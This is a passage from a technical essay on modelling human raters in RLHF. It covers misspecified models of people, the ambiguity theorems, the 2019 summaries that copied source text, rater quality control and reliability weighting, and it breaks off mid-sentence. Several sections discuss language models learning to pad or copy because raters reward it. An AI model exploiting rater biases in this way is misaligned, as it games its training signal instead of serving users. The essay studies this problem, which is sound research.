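A wrong model of a person can produce confident mistakes about what that person values. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rational choice with random noise becomes very confident that the person cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When the person finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole episode to noise and ends up roughly where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

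This counts against the noisy-oracle assumption, but Steinhardt and Evans also explain why a better model might predict less accurately. They imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors elsewhere might bring its accuracy below 99%.

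The comparison is just as close when researchers score models by the probability they give to the whole sequence. If the first model gives boring work a 99% chance every day, it gives the full 100 days a probability of about 0.4%. If the second gives each day's actual choice a 94% chance, its total is about 0.2%, so the first model scores higher even though it is wrong about the person's values.

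Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, but models built on tree structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Sutton made much the same observation in his essay two years later, but Steinhardt and Evans conclude instead that researchers who want to learn people's values need a better test than predictive accuracy.

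Reward-model developers, including Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues, have measured progress by how accurately a reward model predicts raters' choices. In the earlier example, raters chose a longer, worse answer 62% of the time because its extra paragraphs were worth 1.5 points to them. A reward model that counts those points as quality predicts 62%, and so does a rater model that counts them as error. The rater model could prevent the language model from learning to pad its answers, but a developer who compared the two by accuracy would keep the simpler reward model.

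### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this ambiguity as a theorem. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

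Imagine a rational rater who likes accurate answers and picks the more accurate of any two. An anti-rational rater dislikes accurate answers but always picks the answer they like least, which is again the more accurate one. The two raters have opposite goals and make identical choices, so no number of comparisons can tell them apart. The same thing happens in the formula with a rationality parameter, because

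β × (u(A) − u(B)) = (−β) × ((−u(A)) − (−u(B))).

The chance of choosing A is 88% when β is 2 and A is ahead by 1 point, and also when β is −2 and A is behind by 1 point. Reversing the signs of β and every quality score therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged but turns the best response into the worst. The ambiguity described earlier, doubling β and halving every quality score, at least preserves the ranking of responses.

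For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. At the least, there is one that ignores goals and always acts as the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What an observer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores goals and acts as observed | Zero for everything | The person wants nothing |
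| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for all others | Everything the person does is what they want |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for all others | Everything the person does is what they least want |

A Bradley-Terry reward model comes close to the second explanation. It counts anything raters consistently choose as good, and only their inconsistency as error.

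When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't identify the true one. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The three extreme explanations are close to the simplest possible. Someone could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but the result holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

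They also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would accept as reasonable must be far more complex. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

Observers can learn people's goals from behaviour only by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People judge one another's rationality all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a rater model that starts from such assumptions.

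Armstrong and Mindermann thank Christiano, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who all worked on the 2017 RLHF paper, so at least some of them probably knew about the problem.

### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases given some starting assumptions. They simulated people moving through 14-by-14 mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One simulated person planned perfectly, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for twelve in all.

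The researchers had 8,000 demonstrations of each person's behaviour in mazes and tried two ways of learning how that person planned. In the first, they told the network the person's goals in 7,000 of the mazes. The network learned to imitate the person's planning from these, then inferred the goals in the remaining 1,000. In the second, they revealed none of the person's goals but first trained the network on simulated people who planned perfectly. The network then adjusted its model of the planner and its guesses about the goals together.

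Each method's score is the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by pursuing the goals the method inferred. The table averages the results for the people with and without noise.

| Model of the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rational, neural planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed noisily rational, neural planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
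| Learned, with 7,000 known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, with no known goals | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed rational, exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

With a neural planner, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either kind of rationality. But for the people without noise, five of whom were biased, assuming perfect rationality and calculating the plans exactly worked best. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. The averages support that conclusion only for people without noise, because for noisy people the exact planner earned about half as much as the methods that learned.

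This obstacle is also specific to planning. The network lost accuracy by approximating how someone finds a route through a maze, which a rater model for text wouldn't need to do. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against rater models for language than its pessimistic summary might suggest.

When the researchers removed the normative assumption, by leaving out the initial training on perfect planners and revealing no goals, the agent earned only about 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of the perfect planner's moves right in new mazes. The exact planner predicted only 26% but recovered goals worth 98% of the maximum reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy and may explain some of the exact planner's poor predictions. Even so, a developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would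 have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Biases can make people's goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and calculated how much a learner could infer about their goals from their behaviour if it knew exactly which bias they had. They used small random decision problems, a 5-by-5 grid world and a driving task. In the random problems, every bias they tested except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour at some setting of the bias.

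In the driving task, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if they value speed highly, and merges otherwise. The far-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals almost nothing about how much they value speed, while the short-sighted driver's reveals a lot. With four possible sets of preferences, the learner typically gave the true one a probability of about 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver and 25% after watching the most far-sighted, which is no better than guessing.

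The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality instead, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For instance, a short-sighted person in the grid world walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one farther away, and the learner infers that the two rewards are worth about the same.

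In many cases, though, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for rater models, since a developer may know that raters overvalue length without knowing by how much.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Ghosal and colleagues, who found that a noisily rational model worked fairly well even for biased people. The results differ possibly because Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person, whereas Chan and colleagues fixed it at 10, which makes the learner treat the behavior it observes as reliable. Both sets of results come mainly from simulations of people acting in small environments, and neither measures how raters judge a language model's text.

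Even a perfect model of a bias may not be enough to remove its effects. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30 one step later. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

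Suppose another person enjoys buying memberships (1 point), slightly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it. With the same discounting, joining is again worth 1 and exercising −1. The two people behave identically, even if both choose with Boltzmann noise. But an adviser who wanted to help them act without discounting the future should tell the first to exercise and the second to join but not exercise.

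Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is nearly universal when people discount hyperbolically and a learner tries to work out what they would do under exponential discounting. The ambiguity remains even with unlimited data from the same environment and an exact model of the bias. The theorem doesn't apply directly to most RLHF, because discounting matters little when raters compare single answers, but it shows that knowing how someone errs isn't always enough to work out what they want.

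### Does the lesson apply to raters?

Developers who left out a rater model still relied on hand-built psychology, because Bradley-Terry is itself a model of human choice that someone had to pick. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists Boltzmann rationality among the standard models that are much simpler than the real relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the assumption that β is positive and errors are random is normative.

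A defender of general methods could reply that every method builds in something. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, a hand-designed structure that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. A one-line formula builds in about as little psychology as possible, and it works with a reward model of any size. This is a good reply to someone who proposes a detailed cognitive model, but a poor one to someone who proposes a β for each rater, because training can learn those numbers from the labels and they don't prevent the reward model from growing.

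The bitter lesson also depends on computation getting steadily cheaper. In Go, more computation produced more games, with winners determined by the rules, but it doesn't produce more human judgments. It can extract more from each label, as the gains from larger reward models showed, and developers can now have language models produce labels too. Both reduce the harm from random error, but a larger reward model will also learn raters' shared preference for long answers more accurately, and a language model that labels data may have the same bias. For maths and code, where a program can check the answer, more computation does produce more rewards, so the lesson applies well, but developers no longer need raters to judge correctness in those cases.

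A rater model also doesn't have to be hand-built. A network that learned raters' biases from data would fit Sutton's advice to build methods that can discover the complexity of minds. But it can't learn from raters' choices alone which of their tendencies are biases. It also needs cases in which someone knows the right answer, like the 7,000 known goals in the maze experiment. For language, these could be maths problems or answers in which researchers have planted a false claim.

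But these are the cases where developers need raters least. To apply what they learned from them to essays or advice, developers would have to assume that raters make the same mistakes in both. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption about their mazes and called it strong, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. A taste for long answers could plausibly carry over from maths to essays, but whether a rater notices a false claim probably depends much more on what they know about the subject.

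Researchers have started to build explicit models of biased raters for RLHF, as in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Developers could test how well such a model carries over to other tasks by estimating raters' preference for longer answers on maths problems, then checking whether that estimate predicts their disagreements with experts about essays.

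## Quality control as a substitute for modelling raters

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that their raters had been rewarding the wrong qualities in summaries. They changed how they recruited, trained and supervised raters, but kept the formula that turned choices into scores. Better management could explain why they didn't add a better rater model afterwards. It can't explain why they had left one out, because the 2017 correction for random answers had disappeared before anyone knew that the labels were bad.

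### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained one language model to summarize Reddit posts and another to summarize news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Versions that had first learned from human-written summaries did so 6% and 30% of the time.

Raters preferred the copying models. The researchers compared summaries of 1,024 posts or articles at a time, with three raters voting on each.

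| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model beats human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source beat human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Copying model beats version that first learned from human summaries | 80% | 74% |
| Copying model beats first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

No model had been trained to produce the three-sentence extracts, yet raters preferred them to the human summaries by at least as much as they preferred the copying models' output. The preference for copied text therefore came from the raters and was not just a quirk of the reward model.

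One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the source. The instructions didn't mention copying, so a rater who preferred a copied sentence to a false paraphrase was following them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models' summaries were accurate 26 times on Reddit and 29 times on news, compared with 11 and 20 for the versions that paraphrased more. Those versions were often wrong because they swapped people's names or merged separate events.

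Accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters also preferred copies to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were mainly looking for copying, which would let them get through more questions because it is quicker to see that a sentence appears in the source than to work out whether a paraphrase is true. The researchers inferred this from the raters' choices and did not observe anyone doing it.

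They concluded that data quality had limited their results, and that collecting labels during training had made the problem worse. Their system kept retraining the reward model as labels arrived, so by the time anyone identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

The suspected shortcut is a small cognitive model of the rater. A developer could add it to the formula as a bonus for copied sentences, estimate the bonus, and train the language model on the score with the bonus subtracted. The researchers proposed collecting labels in batches and asking clearer questions, but not this kind of correction.

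### The vendor's model of each rater

Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, already had a statistical model of them. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into freelancers' work as hidden tests and used the results to estimate how reliably each person answered. These estimates helped determine how often a freelancer got a test question, and Scale removed people who did badly.

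Scale used its model to manage raters. OpenAI sent Scale a prompt with four possible responses and got back the number of the chosen one, with no measure of the rater's reliability. According to Ziegler and colleagues, customers don't see the details of the test questions or the discarded labels. This division of work may therefore have kept reliability estimates from the people who could have used them in the loss. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't apply to OpenAI's next summarization project, for which the researchers built their own labelling website with a profile for each rater.

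Scale's estimates would have been a poor defence against the shortcut of favouring copying. A question became a test when trusted raters agreed on it, so if they also favoured copying, a freelancer could pass by doing the same. As the trained model's writing changed, freelancers could also learn to recognise the tests, which used text from the starting model.

### A discrepancy in the agreement figures

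To measure label quality, two researchers answered 100 questions from each of two tasks: picking the happiest continuation of a story and picking the best summary of a Reddit post. Five raters had already answered each question. Random guessing among the four options would produce 25% agreement.

The main text reports that researchers and raters agreed on 38% of stories and 46% of summaries. A table in the appendix gives those figures for agreement between pairs of raters, and lists agreement between researchers and raters as 44% for stories and 38% for summaries. The two versions lead to different conclusions about what was wrong with the labels.

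Suppose raters had the same standard as the researchers but answered at random more often. Replacing one researcher in a pair with a rater would shrink the agreement above the 25% expected by chance by some factor, and replacing the other would shrink it by that factor again. For summaries, two researchers agreed 36 points more often than chance, and two raters 21 points more often. A researcher and a rater would then be expected to agree about 27 points more often than chance, or 52% of the time.

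| Pair | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two raters, from the appendix | 38% | 46% |
| Researcher and rater, predicted from random error alone | 47% | 52% |
| Researcher and rater, from the appendix | 44% | 38% |

The appendix figure is close to the prediction for stories but 14 points below it for summaries, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors. Raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which suggests they were applying a different standard and weren't merely careless.

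If the main text is right, the figures for summaries are consistent with random error, and the unexplained gap is in the stories instead. That would be surprising, because the method worked well on stories and failed on summaries. The appendix is therefore more plausible, but two rows may have been mixed up, and that possibility is too little to support a firm conclusion. The questions also came from the starting model, before training had taught it to copy so often.

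### The remedy in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues quoted the 2019 report of a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded, and described how they had changed data collection in response. They began by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. Raters were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by taking shortcuts to finish more comparisons.

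The researchers sent out the main work in large batches and retrained the reward model between them, which gave them time to check the labels. They showed raters cases where colleagues had disagreed, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call. They dismissed the weakest raters and kept good ones for the whole project.

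The researchers also occasionally labelled comparisons themselves to check each rater's agreement with them. From these checks, they calculated a confidence threshold for each rater, above which that person's answers should match the researchers' 80% of the time on average. To choose between finished reward models, they used only labels with confidence above the rater's threshold. Each rater's measured reliability therefore affected which reward model they kept, but not the loss they used to train it.

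Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model that had learned only from examples. If raters' preference between the two had changed over time, that would have suggested their standards were drifting, but the preference stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a change in standards, but not a bias that raters had from the beginning.

### Closer to the researchers

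When comparing summaries from one of these models, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error, the difference may be due to chance. Across the whole training set, raters' agreement with researchers averaged about 73%.

The 2019 raters chose among four options and the 2020 raters between two, so the percentages are easier to compare on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100. On that scale, agreement among researchers was 48 in 2019 and 46 in 2020. Agreement between researchers and raters rose from 17 to 54, or from 28 to 54 if the different figure in the main text of the 2019 paper is right. The summaries and the raters had also changed, but an improvement this large is good evidence that the new procedures helped.

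Discussion had an even larger effect on the researchers themselves, who agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they talked through with each other. Some of their disagreements must have come from oversights or unclear standards that a conversation could settle, although colleagues who discuss their choices may also adopt each other's tastes.

Raters' earlier preference for copying seems to have disappeared on Reddit posts. In 2019, the first three sentences beat human summaries 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple extracts did poorly in their human evaluations. They had also filtered the posts and kept only human summaries within a narrow range of lengths, so better raters may not explain the whole reversal.

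On news articles, the trained raters still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers checked these comparisons by hand and generally agreed with the raters. Some of the 2019 raters' apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable judgments about poor reference summaries.

### Why dropping weak labels didn't help

Quality control can also continue after labelling, by removing the least reliable labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them, and leaving out raters who agreed less with others brought no improvement.

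To see why with a rough calculation, suppose half the labels come from raters who are right 85% of the time and half from raters who are right 65% of the time. A label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² as much as an error-free one, by the measure used earlier for close contests.

| Use of 100 labels | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|
| Count all 100 equally | 25 |
| Keep only the 50 from the better raters | 24.5 |
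| Keep all 100 and weight them by reliability | 29 |

Dropping the weaker raters removes about as much information as noise. Weighting works better because it still uses their labels but counts them less, which is what a separate β for each rater would do.

The gain is still small. Going from 25 to 29 is like having 16% more labels. In this project, doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, so weighting would have added only about 0.2 points. The example probably also overstates how much raters differ, because it uses the project's full range of agreement rates, which partly reflects how hard the comparisons were.

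Once the researchers had dismissed the worst raters and trained the rest to a common standard, weighting each rater by reliability could correct little more. This is the best argument for using quality control as a substitute for modelling raters, although the researchers don't calculate how much weighting would have added. The argument applies only to differences in random error between raters.

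### The screening test of 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers tested applicants before hiring them. They measured how often each applicant agreed with them when flagging sensitive text, such as violent or political content, and when ranking responses. They also graded answers that applicants wrote to delicate prompts, and asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. The informal cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

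The researchers also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) and the unscreened raters 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result shows that a developer can't assume a screened pool will be more consistent, but it doesn't prove that screening made the labels worse. The unscreened group produced no training data and may have judged easier comparisons. The test also selected for sensitivity to different groups' concerns, and people who notice more possible problems with a response may disagree more about which matters most.

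In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how much raters had in common by dividing them into five groups, training reward models on the labels from four, and using the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted those choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they had learned from. Most of what a reward model learns from one group of raters therefore applies to others hired in the same way, including any mistakes the groups share.

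### Practice at other companies

Anthropic managed its early raters much less closely. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used public documents to examine how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba collected human feedback. It reports that for its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic selected the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site. Anthropic did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

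Quality control may have been reason enough for some developers to do without a rater model, but others left one out even without quality control. Anthropic did less to check its raters, which gave it more reason to estimate their reliability, but it weighted equally all the comparisons it kept. It did discard comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which is close to the kind of filtering that had hurt OpenAI's reward models on summaries.

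Recent practice is harder to judge. Chalkidis found that companies usually explain what they ask raters to do but disclose little about how they select and train them. OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 to GPT-5 add nothing about hiring or training raters. Google's first Gemini report mentions the company's best practices without describing any rater training or screening. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms engage and manage the company's data workers.

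If those platforms keep reliability estimates as Scale did in 2019, they may have most of the information needed for a rater model, while the developer has the reward model. The public documents don't show whether the platforms share that information with the developer.

### Removing inconsistent raters

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual checks come too late, because some answers don't express any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. In PRISM, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

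The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical responses from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as answers without an underlying preference. They picked the cases because the scores conflicted, so the sample doesn't show how often raters contradict themselves. A rater who answers at random when they have no opinion also fits the noisy-oracle assumption, with a β of zero on that question.

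Inconsistency that pushes ratings in one direction would be a more serious problem. To look for evidence of this, they used the *PluriHarms* dataset, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected to study disagreement about harmful requests. A hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Li and colleagues wanted many borderline cases, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

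Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts in this dataset that make nearly the same request in different words. Two of these pairs show how individual inconsistency can average out or persist.

| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points | Average scores for the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| How to reverse-engineer software | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |

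Raters were about equally inconsistent on both requests. On the software request, their individual differences cancelled out almost completely. On the reactor request, one wording seemed more dangerous to the group as a whole, so averaging more people's scores wouldn't remove the difference. However, the two reactor prompts may not be perfectly equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown.

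To separate consistent from inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of the rater's scores chosen at random.

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half. The abstract describes this as the effect of filtering, but dropping half the raters would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

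The researchers also simulated votes by five raters at a time, counting a prompt as harmful when most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 reversals when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure seems to combine both experiments, since the 28 reversals together make up 18.7% of the 150 prompts. Removing inconsistent raters would then have reversed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. The dataset also had an unusual number of borderline prompts.

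The measure of inconsistency can also penalise raters for distinguishing between prompts on the same topic. Suppose four prompts about self-harm range from mild to severe. A rater who scores all four at 90 has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent. One who scores them 10, 40, 70 and 95 counts as much less consistent, though they may have judged each prompt more carefully. Filtering by this measure could favour people who react to the topic over people who read the details, which might help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

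Most reward models also learn from comparisons, which aren't affected by a general difference in strictness. The study doesn't show how much filtering would change a Bradley-Terry reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve one.

Even so, their results show that removing raters can change the standard as well as reduce the noise. They also found that background and personality barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen them out when hiring. They suggest having each rater repeat 5% to 8% of their questions. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But with 20 repeated questions and a consistency rate of 80%, chance typically moves the measured rate by 9 percentage points, so the repeats would identify only the least reliable raters.

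### Errors that researchers share

Training, screening and feedback all depended on the researchers' own answers. Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves.

Unless quality is defined as agreement with the researchers, the researchers can misjudge it too, and these methods move raters only as far as the researchers' own position. Suppose response B is 0.3 points worse than response A but 200 words longer. Raters initially add 0.5 points for every extra hundred words, while the researchers unknowingly add 0.2. Training the raters to match the researchers reduces B's lead over A from 0.7 points to 0.1, so the raters still prefer the worse response.

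| Judge | Share choosing B, the worse response |
|---|---|
| Untrained raters | 67% |
| Trained raters and researchers | 52% |
| Judges with no preference for length | 43% |

Quality control has removed most of the error, but the reward model will still rank B above A. The project would look like a complete success because agreement rates can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

A rater model wouldn't automatically do better. If the same researchers supply the answers it treats as correct, it will include their 0.2-point bonus in its estimate of true quality and correct only the difference between the raters' bonus and theirs. Both approaches need a standard from outside that group of researchers, and a developer who has one can use it either to train raters or to fit a model of them.

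### Removing a bias at its source

A defender of quality control could argue that developers who know about a bias should simply tell raters to avoid it. The 2019 instructions didn't mention copying, and adding a sentence about it would have been much easier than correcting for it statistically.

The argument for quality control is strong when the bias comes from how raters work. A rater who looks only for copied sentences never finds out which of two paraphrases is accurate. A correction could subtract the bonus for copying, but it couldn't recover a judgment that the rater never made. Better instructions and enough time can get the rater to read the source, which adds information to the label.

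Raters can also share errors because they all receive the same instructions. The 2019 raters were told to penalize added information, so copying text was the safest choice. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the earlier labels learned different priorities from those its developers used to judge the result. Estimating the raters' reliability would not have revealed this mismatch, because the raters were following instructions.

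Some preferences are also hard to remove by instruction. Stiennon and colleagues told raters that a good summary should be short and to the point, but listed this fifth among six qualities in rough order of importance. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. The researchers call the balance between brevity and coverage an arbitrary decision. Until someone makes that decision, nobody can use an instruction or a rater model to determine how much of the preference for longer summaries is a mistake.

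## What explicit rater models have gained

Statisticians were estimating raters' reliability long before RLHF, and researchers have since applied their methods, along with richer models of judgment, to preference data. The gains have mostly been small with real raters, and the largest come from experiments with simulated raters.

### Weighting raters by reliability

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate judges' error rates without an answer key. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) explains that their method finds the most likely error rates and uses them to improve the consensus labels. The method can start from the majority's answers, measure how often each judge disagrees with them, give reliable judges more weight, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

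Chen and colleagues (2013) applied the same idea to comparisons. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes their model as estimating the quality of items and the reliability of raters together. In this crowdsourced Bradley-Terry model, rater k has a reliability q(k), and

P(rater k picks A) = q(k) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q(k)) × σ(r(B) − r(A)).

This is the constant-error model from the ladder with a separate error rate for each rater. A rater with q = 1 follows the plain formula, one with q = 0.5 picks at random, and one with q below 0.5 tends to pick the worse response.

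Suppose a careful rater has a q of 0.9 and a hurried rater has a q of 0.6. They judge two responses that differ so much in quality that only slips can cause errors. The careful rater picks A and the hurried one picks B. If either response was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are now

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6,

which is a probability of 86%. Counting the votes equally would give a tie. It would take six hurried raters to outvote the careful one.

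The same weighting applies when developers train a reward model with this formula. If the model currently gives both responses the same score, a label from the careful rater moves the scores four times as far as one from the hurried rater.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a similar model in which a rater answers some questions with full commitment and the rest at random. In those terms, the careful rater guesses on 20% of questions and the hurried one on 80%.

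Without an answer key, these methods have the same weakness as agreement rates. A careful rater whose colleagues favour longer but worse responses could get a q below 0.5, and the formula would then count that rater's vote for the better response as evidence against that response.

### Reliability in language-model data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the reliability of real raters in two public datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judged each comparison, the average reliability score was 0.646. In HelpSteer2, where people rated responses for qualities such as coherence, a small group of raters had scores from 0.479 to 0.699, with an average of 0.617. The paper concludes that treating all raters alike is a mistake even in small, selected groups.

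If these scores are the probability that a rater's label is right, they also limit how much weighting could help. By the measure used earlier for close contests, a label from the best HelpSteer2 rater counts for almost three from an average one. Even if every rater had either the highest or the lowest score, and all labeled equally often, weighting would help at most as much as collecting about 83% more labels. In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, that many extra comparisons would have raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

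Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Statisticians usually handle this by pulling each estimate towards the average, and they pull harder when there is less data:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (rater's estimate − average),

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance).

Suppose the average reliability is 0.65 and raters' true reliabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05. A rater who got 4 out of 10 comparisons right would have an adjusted reliability of about 0.63, because bad luck could easily explain the result. One who got 200 out of 500 right would have an adjusted reliability of 0.44.

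In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied this kind of adjustment to 1,394 real raters from PRISM who had scored responses from 0 to 100. He first trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons, then fitted a straight line for each rater to convert the model's score into the score that person would give. The line's slope shows how widely the rater spreads scores, and its offset shows how generous the rater is.

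| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.3 |

The adjusted lines reduced the error by 8.6% without new labels, though developers would need to know who gave each score and have at least six scores from each person. The reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater preferred stayed at 68.3%, because a rising straight line never changes the order of two scores.

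Most of the improvement came from the offsets, and that part remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Developers who collect comparisons instead of ratings already avoid most of this error.

Raj reports some benefits beyond predicting ratings. The Bradley-Terry loss on new comparisons fell by 5.7%, but a minority of unusual raters accounted for the gain, and the loss on a typical comparison hardly changed. In one reinforcement learning test, training on uncorrected scores collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on corrected scores did not.

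These methods improve the ranking of responses very little, which is a better reason for leaving them out than cost, since developers often already have the labels the methods use.

### When a judgment looks biased

A single reliability score can't represent a rater who is careful about arithmetic but easily fooled by a confident tone. Liu and colleagues note that giving each rater a separate β has the same limit, because each rater's β stays fixed across contexts.

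*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, the 2024 workshop paper, instead varies the adjustment from one comparison to another. Later researchers describe it as estimating difficulty from clicks, time spent or a model's prediction. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the paper reports that its reward models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

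A β that depends only on the question can't overturn a majority. If three of four raters make the same mistake, lowering β for that question weakens all four votes equally, and the wrong answer still wins.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* avoids this problem by letting β depend on which response the rater chose. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

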